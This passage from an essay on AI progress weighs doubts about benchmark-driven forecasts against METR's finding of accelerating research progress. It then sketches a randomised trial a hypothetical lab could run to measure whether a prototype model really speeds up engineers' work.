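Finally, some people doubt that a single model could be so decisive. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear answers and so overstate what AI can do in messy real work. According to internal OpenAI data, the length of real tasks its models could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that AI research is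 rapidly becoming more automated, but find it less clear how much this will speed up progress. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks.

METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is evidence against these doubts. thezvi adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that analysis. The doubts and METR's finding could both be correct, because AI may help a lot with research that has a clear score and much less with other work.

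The hypothetical lab could test this with a randomised trial like the one Davidson recommends, once its first month of evaluations shows that wider use is safe enough. It could give 20 engineers the prototype and 20 the previous model, assign the tasks at random, and compare how long each group takes. The tasks should include messy projects as well as ones with a clear score, but nothing that helps build the successor. If the prototype group were barely faster, the sceptics would have a good case that the jump in test scores meant little for real work. If the prototype group finished in a third of the time, the lab would have much more reason to keep the model out of capability research.
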